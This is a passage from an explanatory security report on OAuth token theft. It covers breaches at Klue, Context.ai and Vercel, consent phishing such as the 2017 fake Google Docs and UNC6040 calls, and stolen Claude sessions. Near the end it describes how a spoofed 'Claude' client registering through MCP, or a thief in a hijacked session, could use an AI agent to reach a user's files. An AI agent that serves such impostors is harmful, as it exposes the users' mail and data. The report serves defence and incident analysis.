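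At least some of the tokens still worked two years later, whoever took them. Parameswaran blamed the common industry practice of letting OAuth tokens work until somebody revokes them. By the time of the thefts, there may no longer have been an intruder at the vendor.

### Klue: one day of theft

Klue, based in Vancouver, collects information about competitors for its customers' sales teams and supplies it through a product called Battlecards. The product connects to Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and at least six other services. In June 2026 an attacker took the tokens for those connections and used them to copy sales records. The main accounts of the theft come from Klue, the monitoring company Datadog, and the security company Huntress, which was a victim.

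Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports the findings of the security company CrowdStrike, which had access to all of Klue's systems. On 11 June, the attacker used a compromised GitHub personal access token to add unauthorised code to Klue's integration service, which connects to customers' other software. The code collected credentials for customers' connected services, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity to 12:56 UTC that day.

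The attacker then queried customers' Salesforce accounts with automated scripts. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* cites an analysis by ReliaQuest, a security company that was not a victim. ReliaQuest found that the extraction lasted roughly 24 hours, with almost 1,000 queries in one 15-minute period and other stretches of more than six hours.

The Drift attacker spent days studying Cloudflare's account before exporting anything, but the Klue attacker seems to have simply requested everything. Datadog saw many requests fail because they covered too many records or because Klue's application had no permission to read the data. Huntress (2026) examined its own stolen files and found that many contained routine system logs. One file had a payment company's name in its title but held almost nothing, because Huntress had installed that integration and never used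 it.

On 12 June, Salesforce warned Klue of suspected unauthorised activity coming from its integration service. That morning, Klue shut down the affected part of the service, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials. CrowdStrike found no sign of the attacker in Klue's systems after that day, and no evidence of access to any system unrelated to the integration service. The losses were in customers' accounts with other companies, and Klue said it had no evidence of harm to the content customers kept in its own platform, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026).

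#### How the customers found out

Klue responded much faster than Salesloft had, but some customers still waited a long time for specific information. Huntress says that Klue's general alert of 13 June did not identify who was affected. On 16 June, a sender using the name "mr bean" began emailing Huntress staff, telling them that their data had been downloaded and giving them 48 hours to make contact.

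Autodesk, which makes design software, says it heard from Klue on 16 June, the same day. On 17 June, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disabled the connection to Klue's application. The software company ControlUp learned only on 26 June that someone had accessed its Salesforce data, as it told customers in *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). This was two weeks after Klue stopped the attack and four days after the attackers began publishing data from Huntress and several other companies.

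Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes, subscription details and sales staff's notes about possible deals. It found no passwords or customer credentials in the stolen data. Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf, also technology companies, described similar losses in statements collected by CRN. Outside Salesforce, the known effects were small. Huntress found that the attacker had accessed only information about Huntress employees in Gong, a service that records and analyses sales calls. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) reported no direct impact on customers' recordings or transcripts.

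The Klue thefts may therefore have done less damage than the Drift thefts, in which support tickets contained working keys. But Datadog lists support cases among the records the attacker queried most, and companies with keys in their tickets would have faced the same danger as Cloudflare.

### Disagreements about the Klue breach

#### Which credential the attacker used

Huntress wrote on 18 June that the attacker seemed to have entered with a credential that Klue created for a prototype integration and never disabled after abandoning the prototype. According to CRN, Klue's first public statement mentioned a "legacy credential". *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the regulator FINRA, describes a compromised service-account credential, meaning one that belongs to a program. After finishing its investigation on 30 June, CrowdStrike reported that the credential was a GitHub personal access token.

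These may all be descriptions of the same credential. A developer could have created a GitHub token for the prototype and then forgotten it. The attacker could also have used two credentials, one to enter and another to change the code. CrowdStrike's finding is the most reliable on the type of credential, because CrowdStrike examined Klue's systems, but Klue does not mention a prototype in its summary of the finding. Klue also says there that CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker had obtained the token. An attacker at Salesloft likewise used GitHub personal access tokens of unexplained origin.

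Klue describes the token as "previously compromised", so the attacker or somebody else may have held it for some time before 11 June. The visible attack took about a day, but nobody has said when the token was first compromised.

#### When it began and when the tokens stopped working

Klue told Recorded Future (2026) that the unauthorised activity began on 12 June and ended that morning. According to Datadog's records and CrowdStrike's findings, it began on 11 June, so Klue's early account was probably mistaken.

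The accounts disagree on when Klue finished revoking its customers' credentials. Klue says it replaced the OAuth credentials on the morning of 12 June, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack* gives the same date for the notice telling customers that Klue had deactivated all their tokens. In Datadog's timeline, Klue removed access to Salesforce on 12 June but revoked all customers' credentials, and alerted them, on 13 June. Klue may have dealt with Salesforce first and the other services afterwards, or the companies may have used different time zones. The difference hardly matters for a customer that had connected only Salesforce, because the accounts agree that access there ended on 12 June. A customer that had connected Google Drive or Slack should also check its logs for 13 June.

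Early reports also gave Klue more credit for discovering the attack than its own later summary does. FINRA wrote that Klue had detected the breach, and Huntress wrote that Klue had noticed unusual network connections. Klue's summary begins its account of the response with Salesforce's warning.

#### Who did it

Some coverage counts Klue among ShinyHunters' victims, including TechRadar's report on new Microsoft security features, *A single entry point can rapidly expand to greater enterprise impacts*. Microsoft's article, *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), names the group in its title but labels the Klue intruder separately, as Storm-3138. TechRadar may have assumed that Microsoft's title referred to every case in the article.

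Huntress and FINRA name a different group, Icarus, which appeared in April 2026. Huntress's evidence is good. The contact address in the first extortion email matched one on Icarus's website, and when the sender corrected the address, the website changed too. Icarus then listed Klue as a victim and published data that Huntress recognised as its own. This proves only that Icarus had the stolen data and ran the extortion. It could have bought the data from whoever broke in, but there is no published evidence that it did.

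#### How many companies lost data

Klue's summary does not give the number of affected organisations. FINRA reported that more than a dozen had confirmed they were affected and named 15 of them, including the password manager LastPass and the security companies BeyondTrust and Snyk. Fifteen is a minimum, because the list includes only organisations that discovered the problem and chose to disclose it.

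A figure of nearly 200 companies is much less reliable. On 24 June, Huntress reported that a second unauthorised party claimed to have the data and had produced a list of that many company names. The claims were unverified, and they concerned companies said to have been in contact with Icarus rather than companies known to have lost data. Datadog says that hundreds of organisations use Klue, but that is a count of Klue's customers, not of victims.

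### What recurs

| Vendor | How the attacker got in | What the attacker took | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroku | Machine-account token from an archived repository | Customers' GitHub tokens | GitHub |
| CircleCI | Engineer's stolen login session | Customers' tokens, keys and settings | A customer |
| Salesloft Drift | GitHub personal access tokens, then Drift's AWS environment | Tokens for Salesforce, email and other services | Salesloft, by its own account |
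| Gainsight | Unknown, and possibly not through Gainsight | At least 285 Salesforce tokens | Salesforce |
| Klue | GitHub personal access token | Tokens for Salesforce and other services | Salesforce |

In most of these cases, the attacker started with a credential that the vendor had forgotten or that could do too much. Heroku had left a working token exposed through an archived repository, and Klue had probably kept one for an abandoned project. CircleCI knew about its engineer's access, which was needed for work, so a search for forgotten credentials would have missed it. Gainsight is the exception, since nobody knows where the theft happened. The forgotten credentials in that case were the customers' own tokens, some of them eight years old.

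The vendors also held many customers' tokens in one place, so the attackers did not have to trick or break into each customer. The programs that handle tokens need protection as well as the database, because Klue's attacker collected tokens by changing such a program.

Stolen tokens also make a thief look like the approved application. Microsoft found that the Salesforce thefts did not produce the usual warning signs at login, and that the activity often seemed indistinguishable from legitimate use. But the requests made with Gainsight's tokens came from the wrong network addresses, and the thieves using Klue's tokens requested more data, and had more requests fail, than Klue's application normally would.

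Such differences are visible mainly to the platform and to customers who keep detailed logs. A thief with a copied token connects directly to Salesforce or GitHub, so the vendor's systems record nothing. Gainsight advised customers to rely on Salesforce's logs instead of its own.

The differences may also be harder to spot when the approved application is an AI agent. Battlecards makes much the same requests every day, so a sudden attempt to read everything stands out. An assistant's requests are less regular, and an unusual one could come from a thief or from a user's unusual question.

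## Hostile applications that users or administrators approved

The customers of Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue had approved real products, and thieves later used those products' tokens. An attacker can also register an application and get a user or administrator to approve it. The platform then issues a valid token directly to the attacker, with no vendor in between to notice a theft or warn anyone.

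Carelessness by the person who clicked "allow", a common explanation, fits some of the known cases less well than others. In one, the intruders created the account that gave consent. In another, the vendor denied in its privacy policy what the product was doing.

### The false "Google Docs" of 2017

In May 2017, Gmail users received what looked like an invitation from someone they knew to open a shared document. The link led to a page where an application named "Google Docs", which did not belong to Google, asked for access to their account. According to Google's *Protecting you against phishing*, the application sent the same invitation to the contacts of everyone who granted it access.

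Google said it ended the campaign within an hour. Gizmodo, citing members of Google's security team, wrote that the application was removed 30 minutes after the first report. VICE argued that the attack ended quickly because it spread so fast, reaching large media companies that reported on it at once. An application with the same name that drew less attention might have lasted much longer.

Google estimated that the attack affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. Press reports put the number at a million people. Threatpost's article shows the calculation, which took 0.1% of the one billion active Gmail users Google had last reported. A million is therefore roughly an upper limit, and nobody published an actual count.

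The approval gave the attacker far more access than the campaign used. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, found that the application had asked for permission to read, send, delete and manage email, as well as contacts. Google told Threatpost that the campaign had used contact information and that its investigations showed no other data exposed. Google revoked all the access centrally, so victims did not have to do anything.

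### Phone calls about a Salesforce tool

According to the FBI, the telephone campaign that Google tracks as UNC6040 began in October 2024. The callers posed as IT support and often rang call centres, where they claimed to be dealing with a company-wide connection problem and asked customer-support staff to help them close a ticket. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) reports that the targets were often in English-speaking branches of multinational companies. The targets also included support workers employed by outside firms, according to a Salesforce warning quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

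In many of these calls, the attacker wanted the employee to approve a version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for importing and exporting large numbers of records. The caller directed the employee to Salesforce's own page for connecting applications, where the employee entered a code that linked the attacker's copy of the tool to the company's account. Some copies were modified, and some appeared under another name. One was called "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story.

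The attacker could then query the company's records and export them in bulk. How much attackers got depended partly on their skill and partly on how fast the company reacted. Google's investigators describe one attacker who exported data in small portions and had taken about 10% of it when the company noticed and revoked access. Another began with small tests, then quickly increased the volume and took entire tables.

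Some callers also asked for passwords and multi-factor codes, and the attackers used stolen logins to reach victims' accounts at Okta and Microsoft 365, so a company that removed the fake application might still have had an intruder in its other systems. The extortion demands came days to months after the theft. Google suspected that a second group might be handling them because the delay was sometimes so long.

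Cutting off the attackers was probably harder for Salesforce than it had been for Google in 2017, when the whole campaign used one application. The FBI found that the UNC6040 attackers registered their applications from Salesforce trial accounts, which don't require a connection to a real company. Google's investigators reported that the attackers later switched to accounts they had taken over at unrelated organisations.

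#### What the victims confirmed

In June 2025, attackers stole data from Google's own Salesforce account, which held contact details and noton small and medium-sized businesses. Google disclosed the theft in August, attributed it to "similar UNC6040 activity" and said that the attackers had retrieved data for only a short time before it cut them off.

The insurer Allianz Life suffered a more serious loss. On 16 July 2025, an attacker entered its customer relationship management (CRM) system, which held its customer records. The company discovered the breach the next day, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but by then the attacker had already taken personal data on most of its 1.4 million customers, as the company confirmed to Fortune (2025).

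Cisco (2025) confirmed that a caller had deceived one of its representatives and exported the names, email addresses, phone numbers and other profile details of people registered on its website. Workday's *Protecting You From Social Engineering Campaigns* describes a similar loss of business contact information in a campaign where attackers posed as human resources or IT staff.

Allianz Life, Cisco and Workday did not name Salesforce in these statements or say that an employee had approved an application. Martin and Chittum (2025), in *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks*, note that many victims referred only to a "third-party CRM", which later reports sometimes identified as Salesforce. They also list Adidas and Chanel among the reported targets. Google, Salesforce and the FBI provide good evidence for the false Data Loader, but they described the campaign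 as a whole, so the attacker may have used a stolen password instead at any one of these companies.

### What a careful person could have seen

In 2017 the usual advice to check the web address would have made things worse, because the consent screen was on a genuine Google page. It showed a familiar name and a list of permissions. *“Google Docs” Phishing Attack Highlights Flaws with Google’s OAuth Permissions*, published by The SSL Store, which sells website security certificates, adds that the screen hid the name of the application's developer behind a link. Google had not checked that the name, icon or web address belonged to whoever registered the application.

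One clue on the screen was the request for access to Gmail, which the real Google Docs does not ask for, as Tom's Hardware's *Google Responds To Mass Phishing Attack* points out. A user who knew this could have refused, but most people have no reason to know which Google products ask for which permissions. Tom's Hardware also argues that constant requests from other services had trained people to approve them without thinking. This is plausible, although the article offers it as an observation and not as the result of a study. The number of applications had certainly grown. Cisco Talos reported that its parent company had identified more than 275,000 connected to services such as Office 365, up from 5,500 three years earlier.

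The weakness was also well known. In October 2011, the researcher Andre DeMarre described it on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. DeMarre wrote that someone could name an application "Google, Inc.", that users who trusted both the page and the name would click "allow", and that the application could spread through its victims' accounts. According to VICE, DeMarre reported the problem to Google in 2012 and suggested checking each application's name against the web address of the company behind it. Google paid a small reward but declined to make that check, and said it would look for abuse instead.

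Google could have checked the application's name once, at registration, but left each user to judge it with less information than Google had. Two months after the attack, Google (2017) added a warning before the consent screen for new applications it had not yet verified, though users could still click past it.

The employees who answered the UNC6040 calls also saw a genuine page, this time Salesforce's. Martin and Chittum explain that Salesforce supported a form of OAuth approval meant for devices with few input controls, and that the standard for this method documents a weakness. A person enters a code to approve a program running on another device, but cannot tell from the code whether that device belongs to a colleague or a stranger.

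A careful employee could still have stopped the attack by hanging up and calling the IT department on a known number. Carelessness is a better explanation here than in 2017. But the screen showed little sign of anything wrong, so the employee would have had to doubt the caller, and call-centre staff are paid to be helpful on the phone.

#### Who could approve an application

Companies had also given many employees the power to make this mistake. The FBI describes approval as the task of an administrator or a "sufficiently privileged user". But Martin and Chittum write that, before September 2025, potentially any Salesforce user could use an application that no administrator had installed. These descriptions can both be true if an application gets only the rights of the person who approves it. Any employee might then approve an application, but the application could export the whole customer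 list only if that employee was allowed to.

Support staff often need to look up any customer who calls, so one employee's approval could expose most of the company's customers. But looking up one record at a time is different from exporting them all. Google's investigators recommended that companies strictly limit the permission that lets a user connect tools such as Data Loader, because it allows broad exports.

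In September 2025, Salesforce blocked most users from applications that their company had not installed. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) says that people who had already approved such an application could generally keep using it. However, approvals made by entering a code stopped working. Martin and Chittum warn that a caller who deceives an administrator can still get a fake application approved.

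### Midnight Blizzard and Microsoft's old test application

The attackers who broke into Microsoft's corporate email in 2023 did not need an employee to approve anything. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and published an account of it later that month (Microsoft, 2024).

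The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test environment, separate from Microsoft's live systems, and lacked multi-factor authentication. From there the intruders took over an old test application that still had elevated access to the corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to consent to them. Finally, they used the test application to give the new applications a role that allowed access to corporate mailboxes.

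The mailboxes included those of some of Microsoft's senior leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack* reports that the intruders were in the email system for weeks.

A better consent screen would not have helped, because only the intruders saw one. The access could have been stopped much earlier, when somebody granted it to the test application, or at any later point when somebody could have removed it. Klue may have made a similar mistake with the credential for its abandoned prototype. But Microsoft's forgotten application could also grant powerful roles to other applications, so leaving it in place was rather like leaving an administrator's account unattended.

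The new applications also made the intruders harder to remove, because closing the test account would not have been enough. Microsoft explains that attackers create such applications partly to keep their access if they lose the account they started with.

In the Gainsight case, Salesforce noticed requests from unfamiliar network addresses. Midnight Blizzard made this kind of detection difficult by sending its traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people were also using. Microsoft's investigators instead found the intrusion in the mail system's activity logs, using what they already knew about the group's habits.

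Microsoft said its current rules would require multi-factor authentication in a test environment like this one. That might have kept the intruders out of the first account, but the application would still have had unnecessary access. Microsoft did not explain why a test application had so much access. It advised other companies to review what every application is allowed to do, especially those no longer in use, and to limit mail applications to the mailboxes they need.

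### A Twitch extension that forwarded its users' tokens

Twitch is a service for watching live video, mostly of people playing games. In September 2026, Pandya (2026) of the security company Socket reported in *Malicious Twitch Browser Extension Exposes 30,000 Users’ OAuth Tokens* that a browser extension for Twitch was sending its users' tokens to servers run by a Russian bot service. The extension, Twitch Enhanced Viewer | JeetBot, offered features viewers wanted, such as fewer ads and sharper video in regions where Twitch restricted it.

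To provide these features, the extension sent requests for video through the operator's servers, with the user's token in the web address of each request. The servers would therefore record the token in readable form in their logs. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Malicious Twitch Extension Exposes 31,000 Users' OAuth Tokens* that this token gave access to the user's whole account, unlike the narrower one that Twitch issues for playing a video. Anyone holding it could read and send private messages, post in chat and spend the points the user had earned by watching.

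The Hacker News' *Malicious Twitch Browser Extension Leaks OAuth Tokens From Nearly 31,000 Users* (2026) reports that the extension had 30,000 users on Chrome and 604 on Firefox. These figures come from the browsers' extension stores, not from a count of tokens found on the operator's servers.

The developer and Socket disagree about why the extension sent the tokens. According to the developer's documentation, the servers used the tokens to retrieve lists of video streams, and a new Firefox version no longer sends them. When The Hacker News reported this, a corrected Chrome version was still under review. Socket argues that the extension never needed the account token, because it used the same servers without the token for ten channels, most of them Russian-language.

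That is strong evidence that the extension could have worked without collecting tokens. Socket also found evidence that the operator kept them for a time. A version from January 2026 sent tokens to a separate address set up to receive them, recorded the last one it had sent, and waited five seconds before sending another. Socket concluded that this made sense only if the server was storing the tokens. Neither finding shows that anyone used a token to enter an account, and Mascellino reports no such case.

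Users could not have learned any of this from the extension's Chrome store page or privacy policy, both of which said that the developer would not collect or use their data. The extension had been in the store since June 2025, but the method of forwarding tokens that Socket found in September 2026 first appeared in May 2026. Even an expert who inspected the extension before installing it could have missed code added in a later update.

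The extension also had no OAuth consent screen. Its users had logged in to Twitch as usual, and its broad permission to work with Twitch's pages let it recover the token their browser already held. Removing the extension did not cancel tokens it had already sent. Socket advised users to disconnect all their Twitch sessions as well and log in again.

Another extension disclosed the same practice. Its store listing, copied in Chromeboard's *Reyohoho Twitch Proxy 108*, includes a warning in Russian that the extension passes on the user's Twitch token. Despite the warning, the extension had more than 60,000 users, about twice as many as JeetBot. The disclosure at least gave them a choice. Some may have accepted the risk in return for better video, and others may not have read the warning.

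### False names and broad requests from AI agents

AI agents bring back the naming problem that DeMarre described in 2011. In the Model Context Protocol's standard sign-in, an agent can register itself with a service before asking the user for approval. In *Letting users trust their own MCP clients, without opening a phishing hole*, Loginov (2026) describes how a stranger could exploit a service that accepts any registration by registering a false "Claude" and sending someone a link. If that person approves, the stranger receives access to their files. Loginov writes for Stream Vessel, which connects agents to customers' file storage, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

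Many services avoid this by accepting only well-known agents from a list. But that also shuts out agents that companies build for their own use, and Loginov notes that users have complained about such refusals. Loginov suggests letting each user decide at sign-in which additional agents to trust. This is more flexible, but users then need a reliable way to recognise their own agent, and the name alone is not enough.

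Permission requests are also a less useful warning sign with agents. A request to delete email could have exposed the false Google Docs, because a document editor has no obvious need to do that. An assistant that handles mail, files and code has a plausible reason to ask for access to all three. Like the Twitch extension, such an assistant may also send what it reads to places the user can't see, including tool servers run by strangers.

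## Breaches of AI products that held their users' access: Context.ai, Vercel and later cases

In June 2025 Context.ai released an assistant of this kind, the AI Office Suite. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in their other applications. In March 2026 an intruder got into the company's cloud systems and probably copied some of the users' OAuth tokens. One token gave access to the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, and that account led to secrets belonging to Vercel's customers.

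As in the Drift breach, the attacker used access that the product held for its users, and neither company describes anyone misleading an agent. Later in 2026, thieves went after people's accounts with AI products and companies' API keys for AI models. In those cases there is good evidence that someone used the AI service at the owner's expense, but much less about whether anyone read connected mail or files.

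### From an office assistant to Vercel's customers

The main account of the first intrusion is Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), published on 19 April. Context.ai found and stopped the intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired CrowdStrike, told one customer that it was affected, closed the environment and withdrew the office suite. It concluded only in April, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had also "likely" taken tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.

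Closing the environment did not cancel any tokens already copied. Context.ai has not said exactly where the intruder found the tokens or whether it revoked any in March. The agents reached outside applications through another company's service, which Context.ai did not name.

At least one Vercel employee had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the compromise of Context.ai to take over this employee's Google Workspace account and, through it, their Vercel account. From there the attacker got into a Vercel environment, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those not marked "sensitive".

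Like the settings copied at Heroku, these variables often contain passwords and keys. Marking a variable as sensitive prevents anyone from reading its value back, but customers had to choose this setting themselves. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. Some of those will be ordinary settings rather than secrets, and Vercel has not said how many variables the attacker read.

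The same article contradicts itself about encryption. Trend Micro writes that the variables not marked sensitive were stored unencrypted, but also reports Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel encrypts all of them. Vercel's own account, in which the attacker had to decrypt the variables, supports Rauch. Encrypting the variables gave little protection because the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them, much as happened at CircleCI.

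Two steps in the attack remain unexplained. The token's scope would normally have given the attacker less access than a full login, and neither company has described how the attacker got from the token to control of the employee's account. Vercel has not disclosed how the attacker then used that account to reach its internal systems. Trend Micro suggests that the employee's mail or documents may have contained credentials, or that the Google login may have worked for other systems too. These possibilities call for different precautions. A narrower scope might have kept the attacker out of the mailbox, but it would not have helped if the Google login alone was enough to get into the internal systems.

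The Vercel customers who lost secrets had no dealings with Context.ai. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* describes the incident as effectively a double supply chain attack, first on Context.ai's users and then on Vercel's. For example, a shop that ran its website on Vercel could have lost its database password because a Vercel employee had tried an AI tool for making documents.

Vercel also publishes software packages that many programmers build into their own websites, and an attacker able to alter one could have reached those websites too. On 20 April, after checking with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, Vercel reported that the attacker had not compromised any of its packages.

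### How the list of victims grew

Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026. That morning it published the identifier of the compromised Google application so that other companies could check their own accounts for it, and that evening it added information about where the attack had started. By then Vercel had identified what it called a limited subset of customers with exposed variables, and it advised them to replace their credentials immediately.

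Vercel then searched its logs more widely, checking requests to its network and every time someone had read environment variables. It published the results on 22 April and clarified them the next day. It had found a few more accounts that the attacker had compromised in the April incident. It had also found a few customer accounts with signs of a different compromise, which did not appear to have started on Vercel's systems or to be part of the April incident.

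Vercel contacted the customers in both sets. But a customer that had not heard from Vercel on 19 April could not yet assume that its secrets were safe. Similarly, some Heroku customers learned only weeks after the first notice that an intruder had copied a second database.

On 16 October, almost six months after the disclosure, Vercel announced that it had finished its remedial work and closed the incident. It has not published how many customers were affected. Customers had to do most of their own remedial work outside Vercel. The company warned that deleting a project or even an account was not enough, because a stolen database password keeps working until someone changes it at the database.

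Vercel believes that the compromise of Context.ai's Google application may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, while Context.ai refers only to "some" of its consumer users. The two companies describe the attacker using only one stolen token, the Vercel employee's, and neither names another organisation that the attacker entered with a token from the office suite.

### Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai

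Context.ai wrote in its statement that "Vercel is not a Context customer." Companies usually review a supplier's security before buying from it, but Vercel had no contract with Context.ai to prompt a review. An employee needed only a work account and a few clicks to connect the office suite.

A review of Context.ai might also have examined the wrong product. The company's main business product runs inside each customer's own systems, and the March intrusion did not affect it. The office suite was a separate service for individual users. A security team that asked Context.ai how it protected customers' data could have received an accurate answer about the business product but learned nothing about the office suite that an employee had connected.

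The lack of a contract can also delay warnings. A vendor that has lost data first checks its customer list, and Vercel would not have been on Context.ai's. Context.ai could have recognised Vercel from the employee's work address, but it did not yet know that the intruder had taken tokens.

Context.ai partly blamed Vercel, whose OAuth settings appeared to have let the employee grant such broad permissions in its Google Workspace. Vercel did not discuss its settings in its bulletin, but advised Google Workspace administrators to check whether anyone was using the application. Context.ai could have limited the damage by requesting fewer permissions, and Vercel could probably have done so by refusing the request or requiring an administrator to approve it.

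Google lets administrators see which outside applications their users have authorised and control what those applications can reach. By default, however, users can grant any outside application access to their Google data, according to Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*. It is not publicly known whether Vercel had kept this default.

Companies would do better to start reviews from the list of authorised applications than from the list of suppliers, which leaves out products that nobody at the company bought. Trend Micro recommends treating every authorised application as a vendor, reviewing it at the start and renewing its approval regularly. In a large company this could mean many reviews, most of them of harmless tools. An administrator could reduce the work by removing applications that nobody uses and starting with those that can read whole mailboxes or file stores.

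Agent products are likely to rank high on such a list because they tend to ask for broad scopes. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* points out that these products also keep refresh tokens on their own servers so that an agent can work while the user is away. Arcade sells a competing way to connect agents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this.

The problem can also arise with established products from larger companies. Anthropic's connectors let its assistant, Claude, read a user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the company's Claude account must enable these connectors before employees can use them. But an employee may instead take out an individual plan and try to connect a work Google account to it. The owner of the company's Claude account would have no say in this and might not know about it, so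 the employer would have to block the connection in its Google settings.

If the connection succeeds, Claude can reach whatever the employee can. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes this as mirroring the user's existing permissions, so employees cannot use Claude to open files they could not open themselves. What a personal subscription can reach therefore depends on the employee's job. Claude may be able to open a few folders through a junior designer's account and the company's payroll through a finance director's.

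### What the two companies have not confirmed

The security company Hudson Rock traced the break-in at Context.ai to an employee's computer infected with Lumma. Lumma is an infostealer, a kind of malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies and other credentials and sends them to its operator. The computer was reportedly infected in about February 2026, after the employee downloaded scripts for cheating in the game Roblox.

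Trend Micro marks this infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's bulletin among the sources, but Context.ai does not mention malware in its statement of 19 April. Wiz more accurately calls the explanation unconfirmed. It is plausible, since the CircleCI breach started with malware on an engineer's laptop.

Somebody claiming a connection with ShinyHunters also offered what they said was Vercel's data for sale on a criminal forum. According to Trend Micro, the seller claimed to have about 580 employee records, source code, internal messages and access tokens, and allegedly demanded a ransom of $2 million. Known members of ShinyHunters told BleepingComputer they were not involved, and Wiz suggests a copycat may have used the name. Nobody has published evidence that the seller had the data, and the companies' account of the attack does not rely on any of these claims.

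Rauch wrote that he strongly suspected the attackers had been "significantly accelerated by AI", because they moved surprisingly fast and understood Vercel's systems well. In its bulletin Vercel gave the same two reasons for calling the attacker highly sophisticated but did not mention AI. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts can also list thousands of variables quickly. Trend Micro describes what better evidence might look like, such as an attacker who adapts to errors more fluently than a fixed script would, but Vercel has not published anything of this kind. (Cloudflare drew a different conclusion about the Drift attacker, whose use of AI it regarded as making up for a lack of expertise.)

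One Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported receiving a warning from OpenAI on 10 April that an API key had leaked. Zagoruiko said the key had only ever been stored in Vercel. If this is correct, at least one secret had already leaked nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. This is a single report, and, as Trend Micro points out, it does not show that Vercel knew of the breach on that date. OpenAI usually sends these warnings when a key is found in public, and nobody has explained how this one would have become public.

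#### From 22 months to two

The attack began in February 2026 and lasted about two months, according to a correction Trend Micro published on 21 April, two days after the disclosure. The first version of its article had said that the attack lasted about 22 months, starting with a compromise of Context.ai's Google application in June 2024, and had marked that date as confirmed by Rauch. Trend Micro also withdrew its description of how many customers were exposed, which it said had been overstated.

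There was reason to doubt the first figure, because the office suite whose tokens the intruder took was not released until June 2025. The corrected figure runs from an infection that Context.ai has not confirmed to Vercel's public disclosure, so it does not measure how long the attacker was inside Vercel. Trend Micro dates the entry into the employee's Google account to March, but neither Context.ai nor Vercel has given a date for it.

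### Stolen Claude sessions

In the last week of August 2026, Anthropic began emailing Claude users whose login sessions had been stolen. The sessions did not leak from Anthropic itself. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the emails, in which Anthropic attributed the thefts to general-purpose infostealers on the users' own computers, most of which ran Windows. People typically pick up this malware with an unofficial download, and one affected user traced it to a pirated game.

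The thieves copied session cookies, which websites give to browsers so that users do not have to log in again for every page. With these cookies, they needed neither a password nor an OAuth token. Like the session stolen at CircleCI, a copied cookie works on another computer without a second factor.

OODA Loop's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* reports that Anthropic believes the attackers picked the Claude sessions out of large amounts of stolen data. Anthropic did not say how many people were affected and found no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems, according to InternetUA's *Через крадіжку сесій. Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Engadget's coverage.

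#### What the thieves used

The thieves used the victims' paid allowance of Claude, and some also ran up extra charges. In part of the notice quoted by the security company Malwarebytes, Anthropic told users that stolen sessions were the likely cause if their usage limits seemed to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude.

OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* repeats TechCrunch's account of one subscriber, De Swardt, who tried to measure the loss. De Swardt's usage rose from 45% to 55% of the allowance while no work or scheduled tasks were running. De Swardt asked Anthropic for an itemised list of what had used the allowance but did not get one. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong, suspended the account, cancelled its sessions and the tokens for its coding agent, and refunded £44.49.

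Anthropic responded to the wider campaign by signing affected users out, removing their saved payment cards and refunding the charges it identified as unauthorised. It warned that signing out would stop the stolen sessions but would not remove the malware, which could copy the next session as soon as the user logged in again, so users had to clean their computers first. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the notice, which told recipients that their computers might have been infected "for some time".

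#### What the thieves could have reached

Some of these accounts were probably connected to their owners' mail and files. A user who has set up the Google connectors can ask Claude to find a message or summarise a document, and a thief in the same session might be able to do the same. The thief would not need a copy of the Google token, which would stay with Anthropic, because Claude would use it on the thief's behalf.

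Anthropic tells users that Claude reads connected data only when they explicitly ask for something that requires it. This limits what Claude does on its own, but it doesn't stop a thief who is logged in as the user from asking for the data. Anthropic also stores the data Claude retrieves with the conversation, so old conversations could contain parts of emails and documents. A thief might read those even after the user had disconnected the Google account.

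No published evidence shows that anyone did either of these things. Reporters have quoted parts of Anthropic's notice about usage and charges, but none that mention connected accounts. Anthropic may have looked for access to those accounts and found none, or the notice may only have been about billing. Users with connected accounts have good reason to check their recent conversations for any they do not recognize, although a thief may have deleted them.

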